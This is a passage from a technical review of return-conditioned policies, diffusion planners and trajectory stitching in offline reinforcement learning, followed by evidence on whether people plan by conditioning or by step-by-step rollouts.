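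The first step sets two networks against each other. One network tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster $I$. The clustering network tries to make that prediction worse, by minimising

$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I)$$

where the two $\beta$s set the balance between the terms. Without the first term, the network could put every trajectory in one cluster, which reveals nothing about chance but nothing about behaviour either.

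If each action in the gambling problem has its own cluster, every trajectory with the first gamble gets the label −2.5, including those where the gamble won. Only the safe action has the label 1, so a policy conditioned on the label 1 always takes the safe action.

Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20% chance of failing to use the rightmost column. Half the data come from a strong player and half from one that just stacks pieces in that column and hopes. The other game is a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The table gives the best average return for each method, with a maximum of 1:

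| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL, the value-based method, solves the gambling problem because it already estimates average returns. Return conditioning did no better at 2048 with 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them. Its Connect Four score fell from 0.80 to 0.24 when a simpler network replaced the transformer, while ESPER scored 0.99 with both. These are only three tasks, which Paster and colleagues designed to expose the problem, but the results fit the theory. On the nearly deterministic walking datasets, where luck matters little, ESPER averaged 64 and Decision Transformer 63.

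ESPER's adversarial training is sensitive to its settings, and the method needs a fairly good model of the environment. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) adds that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, so a policy that conditions on that average will mix them.

Their alternative conditions on a learned summary of the future, $z$, instead of a return. Training requires that

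$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to and including the current state. MI is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. The summary can therefore describe what the agent will do, but not how chance will respond. To act, the system samples many summaries, predicts the average return for each, and follows the best one.

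Suppose one action has a 1% chance of giving a reward of 100 and otherwise gives nothing, while another always gives 10. Conditioning on the highest return in the data selects the first action, whose average return is 1. Yang and colleagues' method compares the averages and chooses the second. They prove that if training succeeds perfectly, the return predicted for each summary equals the average return the policy will get. In their tests on a grid where the agent often slid sideways, the method outperformed Decision Transformer by the most when the data came from poor play.

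### How much chance is too much?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues calculate how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target when the environment is almost deterministic. Their bound is

$$\text{target} - \text{average return achieved} \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the highest probability at any step that the reward or next state differs from the usual one. The coverage $\alpha$ is the probability that a recorded trajectory achieves the target return, and $H$ is the number of steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the policy updates its target as Decision Transformer does.

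With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $H = 10$, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2, out of a possible return of 10. If only one trajectory in 100 achieves the target, the limit rises to 10.2, which is more than the possible return, so there is no guarantee. The same is true if the task takes 100 steps, because the limit is then 120 and the possible return is 100.

As in the earlier bound on bad plans, coverage matters because a larger share of successes could be flukes when the target is rarer.

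The loss can be close to the bound. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 0, and both are equally common in the training data. A policy conditioned on a reward of 1 always takes the second action, so its average reward is 0.01. Conditioning on 0.99 instead fixes this, because only the first action gives that reward.

Sometimes no target helps. Suppose a good action pays 1 with a probability of 99%, but people take it only 1% of the time. Otherwise they take a bad action, which pays 1 with a probability of 1%. Each action then accounts for half of the successes:

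$$0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.99 \times 0.01$$

The only returns in the data are 0 and 1. A policy that aims for 1 chooses between the two options at random and earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.99.

### When success is a yes-or-no event

A return of 0.5 is still far better than the 0.02 that people in this last example earned. Russo proves that this is no coincidence. If success is a yes-or-no event and the model conditions on it exactly, the new policy never succeeds less often than the policy that produced the data, even in a stochastic environment. For a single choice, the relative improvement is

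$$\frac{\text{new success rate} - \text{old success rate}}{\text{old success rate}} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q}{\text{mean of } Q}\right)^2$$

where $Q$ is the success rate of each action, and the mean and standard deviation weight the actions by how common they are in the data. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5 to only 0.50005. When conditioning fails in this way, it does so by hardly changing the policy.

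The guarantee no longer holds if we define success as a return above some threshold but care about the average return. Russo gives an example with 100 equally common options. One reliably pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 are volatile, with payments that average 0.5 but are often close to 0 or 1. The table shows what happens if we give all the volatile options a distribution from the middle of Russo's range:

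| Success means a return above | Reliable option succeeds | Volatile option succeeds | Probability of choosing the reliable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

Before conditioning, the policy chose the reliable option 1% of the time. Conditioning with a threshold of 0.8 triples this, because the reliable option nearly always passes. Raising the threshold to 0.99 makes the policy worse than it was before conditioning, because only a volatile option has much chance of reaching that threshold.

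We can keep the guarantee by rescaling each return to lie between 0 and 1 and labelling the trajectory a success with that probability. The chance of success is then proportional to the average rescaled return, so a lucky extreme return raises it only by raising the average. Toussaint and Storkey treated rewards in much the same way.

But this guarantees only an improvement. Suppose the only choices are the safe action and the first gamble, which loses exactly 6 when it fails. After rescaling, the safe action always succeeds and the gamble succeeds half the time, so the conditioned policy still gambles a third of the time. Its average return rises from −0.75 to −0.17. Each time we collect new data with the latest policy and condition again, the odds in favour of the safe action double. After five rounds of conditioning, the policy takes the safe action 97% of the time.

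Pooling data from several goals can undo the benefit of conditioning on success. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that already has a separate policy for each goal. Hindsight labelling first mixes all the agent's actions, whatever goal it was pursuing, and then reweights them by how often they led to each goal. The reweighting always helps, but the mixing may do more harm than the reweighting does good. In their example with two goals, the new policies received about 13% less reward than the old ones, and further rounds can make such policies steadily worse. These losses are more likely when outcomes depend on chance and different goals require different actions in the same state.

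### Planning for bad luck

Search can make the same mistake as conditioning. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action is worth 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another is worth 6 or 4. Trajectory Transformer's beam search selects among outcomes as well as actions, so it selects the outcome worth 10 and takes the first action, although the second is better on average and in the worst case.

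They applied their solution to simulated driving, where the same turn can be safe or cause a crash depending on what another driver does. One model generates possible behaviours for the car, and a separate one generates possible responses from the traffic. The planner tries each behaviour against each response and picks the behaviour whose worst predicted result is best. This planner outperformed the earlier sequence models on several driving tasks. Planning for the worst case makes sense when a mistake can cause a crash, but it would be too cautious for choosing a walk to the museum.

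An opponent's mistakes can also make a reckless move look skillful, because the move earns a high return when it goes unpunished. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) labels each action with the average return it would bring if both sides played their best from then on. In one of the paper's games, the opponent's best reply to an action leads to a position worth 5 with a probability of 90% and one worth 15 otherwise. The action's label is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so the policy favors another action that always returns 8. The method had the best worst-case results on average across five small artificial games. However, its labels come from value-based learning, so it gives up much of the simplicity that made return conditioning attractive.

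*RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) changes the guidance in diffusion planners. The usual return predictor gives one number for each draft plan, but Gong's predicts a distribution of possible returns, so guidance can raise the average of, say, the worst 10%. The user can make each plan more cautious or bolder without retraining. Gong reports higher returns, better worst-case results and fewer safety violations on walking tasks with random penalties and on navigation through risky areas.

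This works best for luck that remains once the route is fixed, such as a random penalty along the way. Gong's planner still generates the future states, so a draft plan could include a lucky change of state, and the predictor would score the plan as if that change had already happened.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A policy can also go wrong when nothing random happens after it acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two closed boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. We train a model on records that include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

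The model correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When it has to choose, it picks a box at random, as it should. But if it then conditions on its own choice as if the expert had made it, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, when the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In causal reasoning, an intervention sets a variable from outside, so its value tells us nothing about the usual causes of that variable. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observed result, the two ways of updating are

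$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as an intervention. The second formula leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the evidence from an expert's choice, because no expert made this one. The model still learns from the result of its action.

Ortega and colleagues also tried a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 once and wins nothing. The probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it counts its own choice as evidence of which machine is best, that probability rises to 33% despite the loss. In three runs of 20 rounds, the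 model that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine twice. The model that treated its actions as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

The same problem affects planning for a goal. Suppose a town's bridge is open to walkers on half of all days, and locals, who know which days, take another route when it is closed. Everyone in the records who headed for the bridge got across, so a model trained on those records without the timetable predicts that this route always works. A visitor who follows the model's plan gets stuck half the time. Conditioning on "arrives by the bridge" in effect assumes that the bridge is open that day, but choosing that goal has no effect on whether it is.

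ESPER wouldn't fix this, since heading for the bridge succeeds on average in these records. Yang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply either, because it assumes that actions will have the same effects for the agent as they had in the data, which isn't true here.

One way to train a model to avoid self-delusion is to let it act while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the episode continues from the model's own action, so the model learns not to treat its past actions as evidence about the hidden fact. This requires an expert to be available during training. With records alone, we can't tell what the expert would have done after a different action, even if the dataset is unlimited. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem and argued that any solution needs assumptions about what the hidden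 facts might be.

The problem is small when the model's observations reveal the hidden facts, for instance if a camera shows whether the bridge is open. Luck is also less of a concern when a language model learns from its own successful answers. Each word it writes is added to the text, so, as Russo points out, the environment is deterministic. This no longer holds once the model also receives user replies or tool results, which it can't control.

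## Can it produce a plan better than any in its data?

A conditioned model can produce a plan that isn't in its data, mostly by joining parts of different trajectories. Policies conditioned on the return of a whole trajectory are bad at this. Diffusion planners can do it if their design encourages it, and some have reached goals several times farther away than any training trajectory went. There is little evidence that conditioning on a higher return than any in the data is enough to achieve that return.

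### What the data may lack

The shortest recorded walk from the junction to the museum took five blocks. If we ask for four, no recorded walk matches, so the model's answer depends on how its network extrapolates. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues sometimes got higher returns than any in their data by asking for them. But a model that learns from fixed records can't check whether a four-block route exists.

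If we ask for five blocks, the lane matches that request, but only 5 of the 100 walkers took it, so the model may have too few examples to learn from.

People may also have walked every part of a good route, though nobody walked it from end to end. Combining the parts is called stitching. A stitched route can have a higher return than any recorded trajectory without requiring unfamiliar actions.

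### When good results are too rare

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which a return-conditioned policy needs an enormous amount of data even though the environment isn't random. We can picture it as a choice between two rooms. In the good room, the right action earns 1 per step, but people in the data took it only 10% of the time. In the poor room, the right action earns 0.5, and people took it half the time. One wrong action in either room ends the rewards.

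Suppose an episode has 20 steps, the first of which is the choice of room, and people chose each room equally often. The table shows what the policy does for different target returns:

| Target return | Probability in the good room | Probability in the poor room | Policy chooses the good room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.125 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.0078 | 10% |
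| 10 | 0.00000000009 | 0 | 100% |

Raising the target from 0 to 3 makes the policy less likely to choose the good room, because a run of right actions was more common in the poor one. With a target of 0, the policy favours the good room but takes the wrong action there. The target has to exceed 9.5, the highest return possible in the poor room, before the policy reliably makes the right choice. Only about one recorded trajectory in 20 billion has a return that high. For an episode of $H$ steps, the number of trajectories needed is on the order of $10^{H/2}$, so every two extra steps multiply it by ten.

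Dynamic programming needs only examples of the individual steps. About 5 trajectories in 100 include the right action in the good room, which is enough to learn that it pays 1 and leaves the agent where it was. The value of the good room with $n$ steps left is then

$$V(n) = 1 + V(n-1) = n$$

With 19 steps left, the good room is worth 19 and the poor room 9.5. This works because the room works the same way at every step. If the planner had to learn the action's effect separately for each step, it would also have too little data, since hardly anyone in the records stayed in the good room for long.

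Brandfonbrener and colleagues also derive a general bound on what imperfect training costs:

$$\text{ideal return} - \text{actual return} \le \frac{C}{\alpha} H^2 \sqrt{2L}$$

The "ideal" policy is one that conditions exactly. $L$ is the trained policy's average divergence from it, and $C$ limits how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the data do. The coverage $\alpha$ is now the lowest probability, from any state, that the recorded behaviour goes on to meet the target. Under standard assumptions, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data. A target that is ten times rarer therefore needs 10,000 times as much data for the same guarantee, though a network may do better than guaranteed.

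A simple navigation test showed the effect of coverage. The data were 100 random walks, and the goal was a region in the middle of a plane. When a ring around the goal carried a penalty, almost none of the walks had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to get one. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, the policies did well with the same kind of walks, though not as well as the value-based method IQL.

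### Joining two recorded walks

Stitching can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose a visitor at the station wants to reach the museum, and the town looks like this:

```
Harbour ---+              +---> Museum
           |              |
           +---> Square --+
           |              |
Station ---+              +---> Market
   |
   +-------> Park
```

We have records of 200 walks, with a reward of 1 for reaching the museum:

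| Recorded walk | Walkers | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour, square, museum | 100 | 1 |
| Station, square, market | 50 | 0 |
| Station, park | 50 | 0 |

The best route from the station goes through the square to the museum, but nobody in the records took it. If we condition the policy on a return of 1 at the station, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. If we condition it on a return of 0, the policy goes to the square half the time and then continues to the market, as everyone who reached the square and got a return of 0 did.

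We could request a return of 0 at the station and switch to 1 at the square. A policy that takes only the current state and the requested return as input would then reach the museum half the time. Decision Transformer also takes the earlier steps as input, and no walk in the data that began at the station and passed through the square had a return of 1, so it has no example to imitate after the switch.

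Value-based learning finds the route by working backwards. The harbour walks show that going from the square to the museum is worth 1, so being at the square is worth 1. Going from the station to the square is therefore also worth 1, while going to the park is worth 0.

The problem is that the return-conditioned policy learns only from the outcomes of complete walks. Conditioning itself doesn't require this. Suppose a generative model assumes that the next step depends only on where the walker is now. Of the 150 people who passed through the square, 100 went to the museum, so the model gives the unrecorded route from the station a probability of

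$$\frac12 \times \frac{100}{150} = \frac13$$

Conditioning on arrival raises this probability to 1. Doob's formula stitches in the same way, because it calculates the probability of success one step at a time. The assumption would mislead us if the records left out something important, such as the fact that only the people from the harbour had museum tickets.

A neural network might still stitch recorded runs together by generalising to a target that none of them achieved. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on a task in which a point had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Some recorded runs went upwards from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS, a simple network that takes only the present state and the target as input, did almost as well as the value-based methods. Decision Transformer failed completely because it continued to the top, like the recorded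 runs from the start.

They then added runs that went right from the start, and RvS failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the usual behaviour until it reached a state where the recorded runs led to the goal. The requested return had not made it choose the correct direction at the start. One of the value-based methods also struggled with the added runs.

A possible remedy is to add some value learning to the policy. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) supplements supervised learning with an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal, and has the policy maximise that estimate. This improves stitching without dynamic programming.

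### How a diffusion planner combines trajectories

Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight trajectories. It could then generate V-shaped ones by switching from one straight trajectory to another where the two crossed.

They attribute this to Diffuser's local corrections. The network only makes each step fit its neighbours, so the whole trajectory doesn't have to resemble a recorded one. It can produce a V from straight-line data because most short stretches of a V look like part of a straight line.

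Later work supports the principle but shows that Diffuser's network doesn't follow it closely. In *What Do You Need for Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Planning?*, Clark and Shkurti (2025) showed that distant steps can influence each other within a single round because the network repeatedly compresses the sequence. They also tested this network and a transformer on six tasks, including mazes and block stacking, and found that both tended to memorise training trajectories. A plan counted as memorised if a single training trajectory contained all its parts, such as the junctions it passed through. Diffuser's V-shaped paths therefore show that a diffusion planner can combine trajectories, but they don't show that it usually will.

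Clark and Shkurti identify two properties that make combination more likely. The network should correct each step using only nearby steps, and it should treat a movement the same way whenever it occurs. A robot trained only on examples of picking up a block at the start of a task could then also pick one up halfway through. Their network, Eq-Net, has both properties because it uses small filters and never compresses the sequence. Both properties mattered in their tests, but using only nearby steps mattered more.

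Other methods have a similar effect. Frequent replanning makes each short plan depend on only a few recent states. Shifting the training trajectories by a random number of steps trains the network to ignore the timing of a movement. Training on more data also made the networks rely more on nearby steps, but robot datasets are often small. The ones used here had between 50 and 1,000 trajectories.

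Eq-Net's plans were about as varied as those from more computationally intensive methods. Variety doesn't guarantee quality, because a new combination can be worse than every recorded trajectory. But when Clark and Shkurti fixed the goal by inpainting, Eq-Net also performed well on goals that required combinations absent from its training data.

### Does stitching require value learning?

The museum example depends on both groups of walkers passing through exactly the same square. Real trajectories rarely meet so neatly. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which hardly ever does. They therefore distinguish two kinds of stitching:

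- In exact stitching, one recorded trajectory leads from the start to some waypoint, and another leads from the same waypoint to the goal.
- In generalised stitching, the two trajectories have different waypoints, and the learner has to bridge the gap.

To test both, they built a grid on which an agent picks up boxes and puts them on targets. For exact stitching, the agent learned to move boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter, and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. For generalised stitching, some boxes started on their targets during training, but none did in the test.

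They compared temporal difference (TD) learning with Monte Carlo learning. TD learning is the step-by-step updating that value-based methods use. Monte Carlo learning uses only what happened later in the same trajectory, as do the hindsight labels of a return-conditioned policy. The usual view is that only TD learning can stitch.

The exact stitching results partly support this view. With one box, a TD method was almost perfect on the diagonal task, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. But the TD method got worse with more boxes and never succeeded with four. The agent sometimes moved one box towards the final quarter too early, which created an arrangement it had never seen in training.

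Monte Carlo methods could stitch on the generalised task. After learning to move two boxes with a third already in place, most methods did nearly as well when they had to move all three. The exception was a Monte Carlo method that probably explored too little. Enlarging the networks from two layers of 256 units to two blocks of four layers, with 1,024 units per layer, improved the test results of both TD and Monte Carlo methods. Network size made a much larger difference than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo learning.

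Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested critics, which estimate how good an action is for reaching a goal. They did not test conditional generators or even a separate policy network, and their agents collected their own data. Learning from complete outcomes doesn't seem to rule out stitching in conditional generators either, because a network can treat similar states alike. But we can't conclude that a larger Decision Transformer would stitch. They also measured the effect of network size only on the generalised task, where every test state could already have appeared in training.

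### Adding stitched trajectories to the data

We can join recorded trajectories ourselves and train on the result, instead of relying on the network to stitch them. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, report results for this approach with RvS in mazes where each recorded trip stayed within one region and neighbouring regions overlapped by a single block. In the large maze, adding artificial examples to the original data raised RvS's success rate from 3% to 38%.

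The difficulty is finding trajectories that can really be joined. Two points on either side of a wall are close together in a straight line but may be a long walk apart. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, deal with this in four steps:

1. Learn a representation of states in which the distance between two states approximates the number of steps needed to get from one to the other.
2. Take the end of one recorded piece and find another piece that starts a suitable number of steps away.
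3. Have a diffusion model propose actions to fill the gap, use a learned dynamics model to predict where they lead, and feed the error back to improve the proposal.
4. Add the joined trajectory to the data and train a value-based method as usual.

Across 14 maze and manipulation tasks, ASTRO raised the average score of IQL from 36.1 to 45.5 and that of FQL, a newer value-based method, from 55.5 to 65.7. With DiffStitch, an earlier stitching method, the averages were 39.0 and 58.9. On four of the harder tasks, FQL averaged 36.8 with ASTRO, but 25.9 with a variant that used straight-line distance to help choose which pieces to join.

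These gains were for methods that can already stitch in principle, so they also show that value estimates can spread poorly between short, separate trajectories in practice. Even with ASTRO, IQL never succeeded in the giant maze for the four-legged robot, and FQL's score rose only from 5.3 to 10.4.

Diffusion planners have benefited less from training on artificially joined trajectories. Yoon and colleagues trained three planners on such data and compared them with versions that were trained on the original short trajectories and replanned at regular intervals. In the medium and large mazes, the planners trained on joined data had lower success rates in 10 of 12 comparisons. Neither version of any planner solved the giant mazes.

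### Composing short plans

CompDiffuser, by Luo and colleagues, leaves the data alone and joins plans as it generates them. It represents a long plan as $K$ short, overlapping pieces, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_K$. Given a start $s$ and a goal $g$, the probability of the whole plan is

$$p(\tau \mid s, g) \propto p(\tau_1 \mid s, \tau_2)\left[\prod_{k=2}^{K-1} p(\tau_k \mid \tau_{k-1}, \tau_{k+1})\right] p(\tau_K \mid \tau_{K-1}, g)$$

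Each piece depends only on its neighbours, so the whole plan can be new as long as the pieces resemble those in the training data. The model starts with noise in every piece. In each round, it removes some noise from each piece in turn, using the overlapping parts of the neighbouring pieces. Over many rounds, information about the start and the goal spreads along the chain.

The training trips in OGBench's stitching mazes cover at most four blocks, while the tests require up to 30. The table gives success rates in per cent. Goal-conditioned cloning is plain supervised learning with hindsight goals:

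| Maze | Goal-conditioned cloning | Best value-based method | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 45 | 94 | 96 |
| Four-legged robot, large | 3 | 67 | 86 |
| Four-legged robot, giant | 0 | 21 | 65 |
| Humanoid robot, medium | 29 | 96 | 91 |
| Humanoid robot, large | 6 | 31 | 72 |
| Humanoid robot, giant | 0 | 12 | 67 |

Goal-conditioned cloning fails as the museum example would suggest. The value-based methods can stitch, but they also do badly when the goal is far away. CompDiffuser's lead is largest in the giant mazes.

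Part of this lead comes from planning only the robot's position and having a separate network control its legs. When CompDiffuser also planned the positions and velocities of the four-legged robot's joints, its success rate in the giant maze fell from 65% to 28%, not far above that of the best value-based method. The lead also depends on replanning when the robot strays from the route. Without replanning, CompDiffuser succeeded only 27% of the time.

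The user has to choose the number of pieces. In the giant point maze, nine or ten worked best, which matches the natural length of the route. With more pieces, the plan went back and forth to use up the extra steps. Luo and colleagues warn that errors can build up along a long chain until the plan can't be followed.

CompDiffuser can combine trajectories that show different skills, as well as trajectories from different places. In one task, the four-legged robot had to walk to a ball and then dribble it to a goal. Some training trajectories showed walking without the ball and others showed dribbling, but none showed the whole task. CompDiffuser produced complete plans and outperformed the other methods.

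Searching over the joins can help further. Yoon and colleagues planned routes between landmarks in advance and solved 75% of the tasks in the giant maze for the four-legged robot. Another version, which searched from several places at once, often found routes that were too long. In the giant point maze, it succeeded 26% of the time with a limit of 1,000 steps and 86% with a limit of 2,000, so a planner can reach a goal by stitching and still take a poor route.

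The joins can also go wrong. If one piece of a plan passes a building on the left and the next piece, where they overlap, passes it on the right, averaging the two gives a path through the building. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) argues that averaging or overwriting the overlaps is a mathematically incorrect way to combine the pieces. Its method gives each piece an energy, which is low when the piece is plausible, and looks for the whole trajectory with the lowest total energy. The search therefore accounts for how changing one piece affects its neighbours. The paper reports the best success rates so far on a range of OGBench stitching tasks, at nearly the speed of the simpler methods.

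## Do people plan by conditioning or by rollouts?

There is good evidence that people sometimes plan by simulating the future step by step, but they usually look only a few steps ahead and consider few options. These options often come to mind without an obvious search, which is closer to sampling from a generative model. Human planning therefore looks more like the hybrid planners, which search among generated plans, than like conditioning alone. Millidge may still be right that deliberate planning is mostly conditioning, but few experiments directly compare conditioning with rollouts.

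### Millidge's argument

Millidge's essay asks how people come to act on values such as honesty. Its claim about planning has four premises:

1. The brain can do few calculations in sequence. Millidge estimates that each region of the cortex is equivalent to at most six layers of an artificial network, and the whole brain to no more than about 50. The brain can run longer calculations by using the same regions again, but this takes time.
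2. The brain has no built-in tree search. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has to learn from experience how to plan.
3. The brain has a rich world model, which it learns by predicting what it will see and hear, including what people say. The model contains concepts such as "what I should do", so a person can condition on them as easily as on a place.
4. People can simulate a plan step by step, but they do it slowly and have trouble keeping track of the imagined situation.

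Millidge concludes that deliberate planning mostly works by conditioning, and gives Diffuser and Decision Transformer as examples of the same method in machine learning.

The essay also explains why people would condition on a value. We learn what to do about hunger and cold from the strong rewards and punishments they produce. Someone who is fed, warm and free for the afternoon gets little guidance of this kind. According to Millidge, such a person instead asks "what should I do?" and uses their world model to answer from what their culture has taught them. For example, a visitor to a new town might go to the museum because that is what visitors do.

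The essay is explicitly speculative and cites no experiment comparing conditioning with rollouts. Its premises make long searches unlikely, but people could use short searches or habits instead of conditioning. Limited sequential computation is also a problem for some kinds of conditioning, such as Diffuser's repeated denoising.

### Replies to the argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work influenced the essay, agrees that the brain has no built-in procedure for simulating one time step after another. He adds that people might learn to do this as a strategy. Millidge agrees, so they differ mainly on what "model-based" means. Millidge applies the term only to systems that use their models for explicit rollouts, while Byrnes uses it more broadly.

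Byrnes also doubts that words are special, because we can value one meaning of a word and not another, some people struggle to put their values into words, and people differ in how much they talk to themselves. Millidge replied that he meant "linguistic" to cover abstract concepts in general, which mostly correspond to language. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, because we can't identify someone's target just by asking them.

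Another commenter argued that older drives still steer behaviour after people have met their basic needs, because evolution had to make people want status and children as well as food, and the body keeps sending signals that act as rewards. Byrnes made a similar point about status. Millidge accepted that status is directly rewarding, but argued that people pursue it through the values of those around them. On this view, the drive motivates people to pursue a target set by a learned concept, so the same drive can lead to very different behaviour in different societies.

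Another objection was that some people, such as athletes and company founders, optimise very hard. Millidge answered that the essay is about how people pursue outcomes, which they do mostly by using answers they have already learned, along with a learned approximation of search.

### How could we tell the two apart?

A visitor trying to reach a museum could search by imagining the route after a left turn, then the route after a right turn, and comparing the results. With conditioning, the visitor would think of the museum and a route that ends there would come to mind.

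A person could imagine the route in order using either method, because a language model also writes a plan from start to finish. Working out an option, finding that it fails and rejecting it is better evidence of search. Search should also take longer when there are more steps or options to examine, but thinking time is weaker evidence because a generative model that refines a draft over several rounds might need more rounds for a harder plan.

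Choices are even weaker evidence, because a practised person, like Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer, could have learned to give the answers that a search would give.

The experiments below use goals that are easy to check, such as winning a game or collecting money. They can show how people plan toward these goals, but not whether people plan the same way when the goal is to be considerate.

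### Signs of step-by-step simulation

The most direct evidence for rollouts comes from a brain-recording study that Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*. Participants memorised a loop of nine objects. They then decided whether to accept offers, each of which specified a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the sequence. For example, an offer might start at the taxi, reward animals and stop at the first red object. Each rewarded object added 2 points and every other object subtracted 1, so passing two animals and two other objects would earn 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2 points.

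If people go through the loop one object at a time, starting one object earlier should produce the same sequence of brain activity after a short delay. The researchers found this pattern in participants whose choices suggested they were using the loop's structure. It appeared first in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, and a week later in the prefrontal cortex as well.

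A method that produces the total in one step wouldn't explain the delay, so the study is good evidence that people can run a rollout and use its score to decide. But each offer involved only one sequence, and participants had to add up points along it. People might use a different method to choose a route through a town.

In another experiment that Chen, Callaway and colleagues analyse, participants had 15 seconds to plan and follow a route through a branching network, and they could see the reward at each point only while looking at it. They tended to look next at unexplored points on the paths with the most reward so far. They also looked back at the previous point more often than chance would predict, perhaps because they were abandoning one branch to try another. This looks like search, though the participants also had to move their eyes to see the rewards.

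### Looking ahead in a board game

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game like tic-tac-toe on a four-by-nine board, where the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. They fitted a search model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting useful patterns of pieces. It repeatedly extends the most promising line of play, assuming the opponent will make the best reply, and drops lines that score badly. To imitate human mistakes, it sometimes overlooks a pattern.

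The model predicted 41% of the moves that 40 people made against each other. Comparisons with 22 other models showed that the tree search was necessary to predict people's choices well. Its search correlated at 0.35 with how long people thought. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares in its search correlated at 0.54 with where the participants looked.

Thirty people then played five sessions each. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move, and their average rating rose by 90 points. On the standard Elo scale, a 90-point advantage gives an expected score of about 63%. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The 36 points alone would give an expected score of 55%. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

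To check their measure of depth, they gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. People planned further ahead when they had more time, as we would expect if depth reflects computation. But they didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

The estimated depth of four to six moves probably exaggerates how far people look ahead in detail. The model plans later moves only loosely, and a version that stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower estimates. In both versions, estimated depth increases with practice.

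These results favour search over the alternatives that van Opheusden and colleagues tested, none of which was a generative model conditioned on winning. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) trains networks on people's moves in the same game to estimate how well any model could predict them. Such a network can predict moves without an explicit tree search, so accurate predictions don't prove that people search. The links with thinking time and eye movements are therefore important, though only moderate.

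*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) varies how far ahead people need to think. Participants traced a path through a grid to collect gems without visiting any point twice. In some problems, always going to the nearest gem worked. In others, this led to a dead end, and participants had to plan a route to as many as eight gems. They tended to plan only as far as each problem required. We would expect this if looking ahead is possible but takes effort, as Millidge believes.

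### Playing a game for the first time

Practised players may have learned answers that they once had to work out. To avoid this, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented 121 variations on tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules. They asked 238 people to judge how each game was likely to end before they had played it.

They compared the judgements with several models that simulate whole games. Their own model looks only one move ahead. It scores each move by how much it advances the player's goal and blocks the opponent's, then chooses a move $a$ with probability

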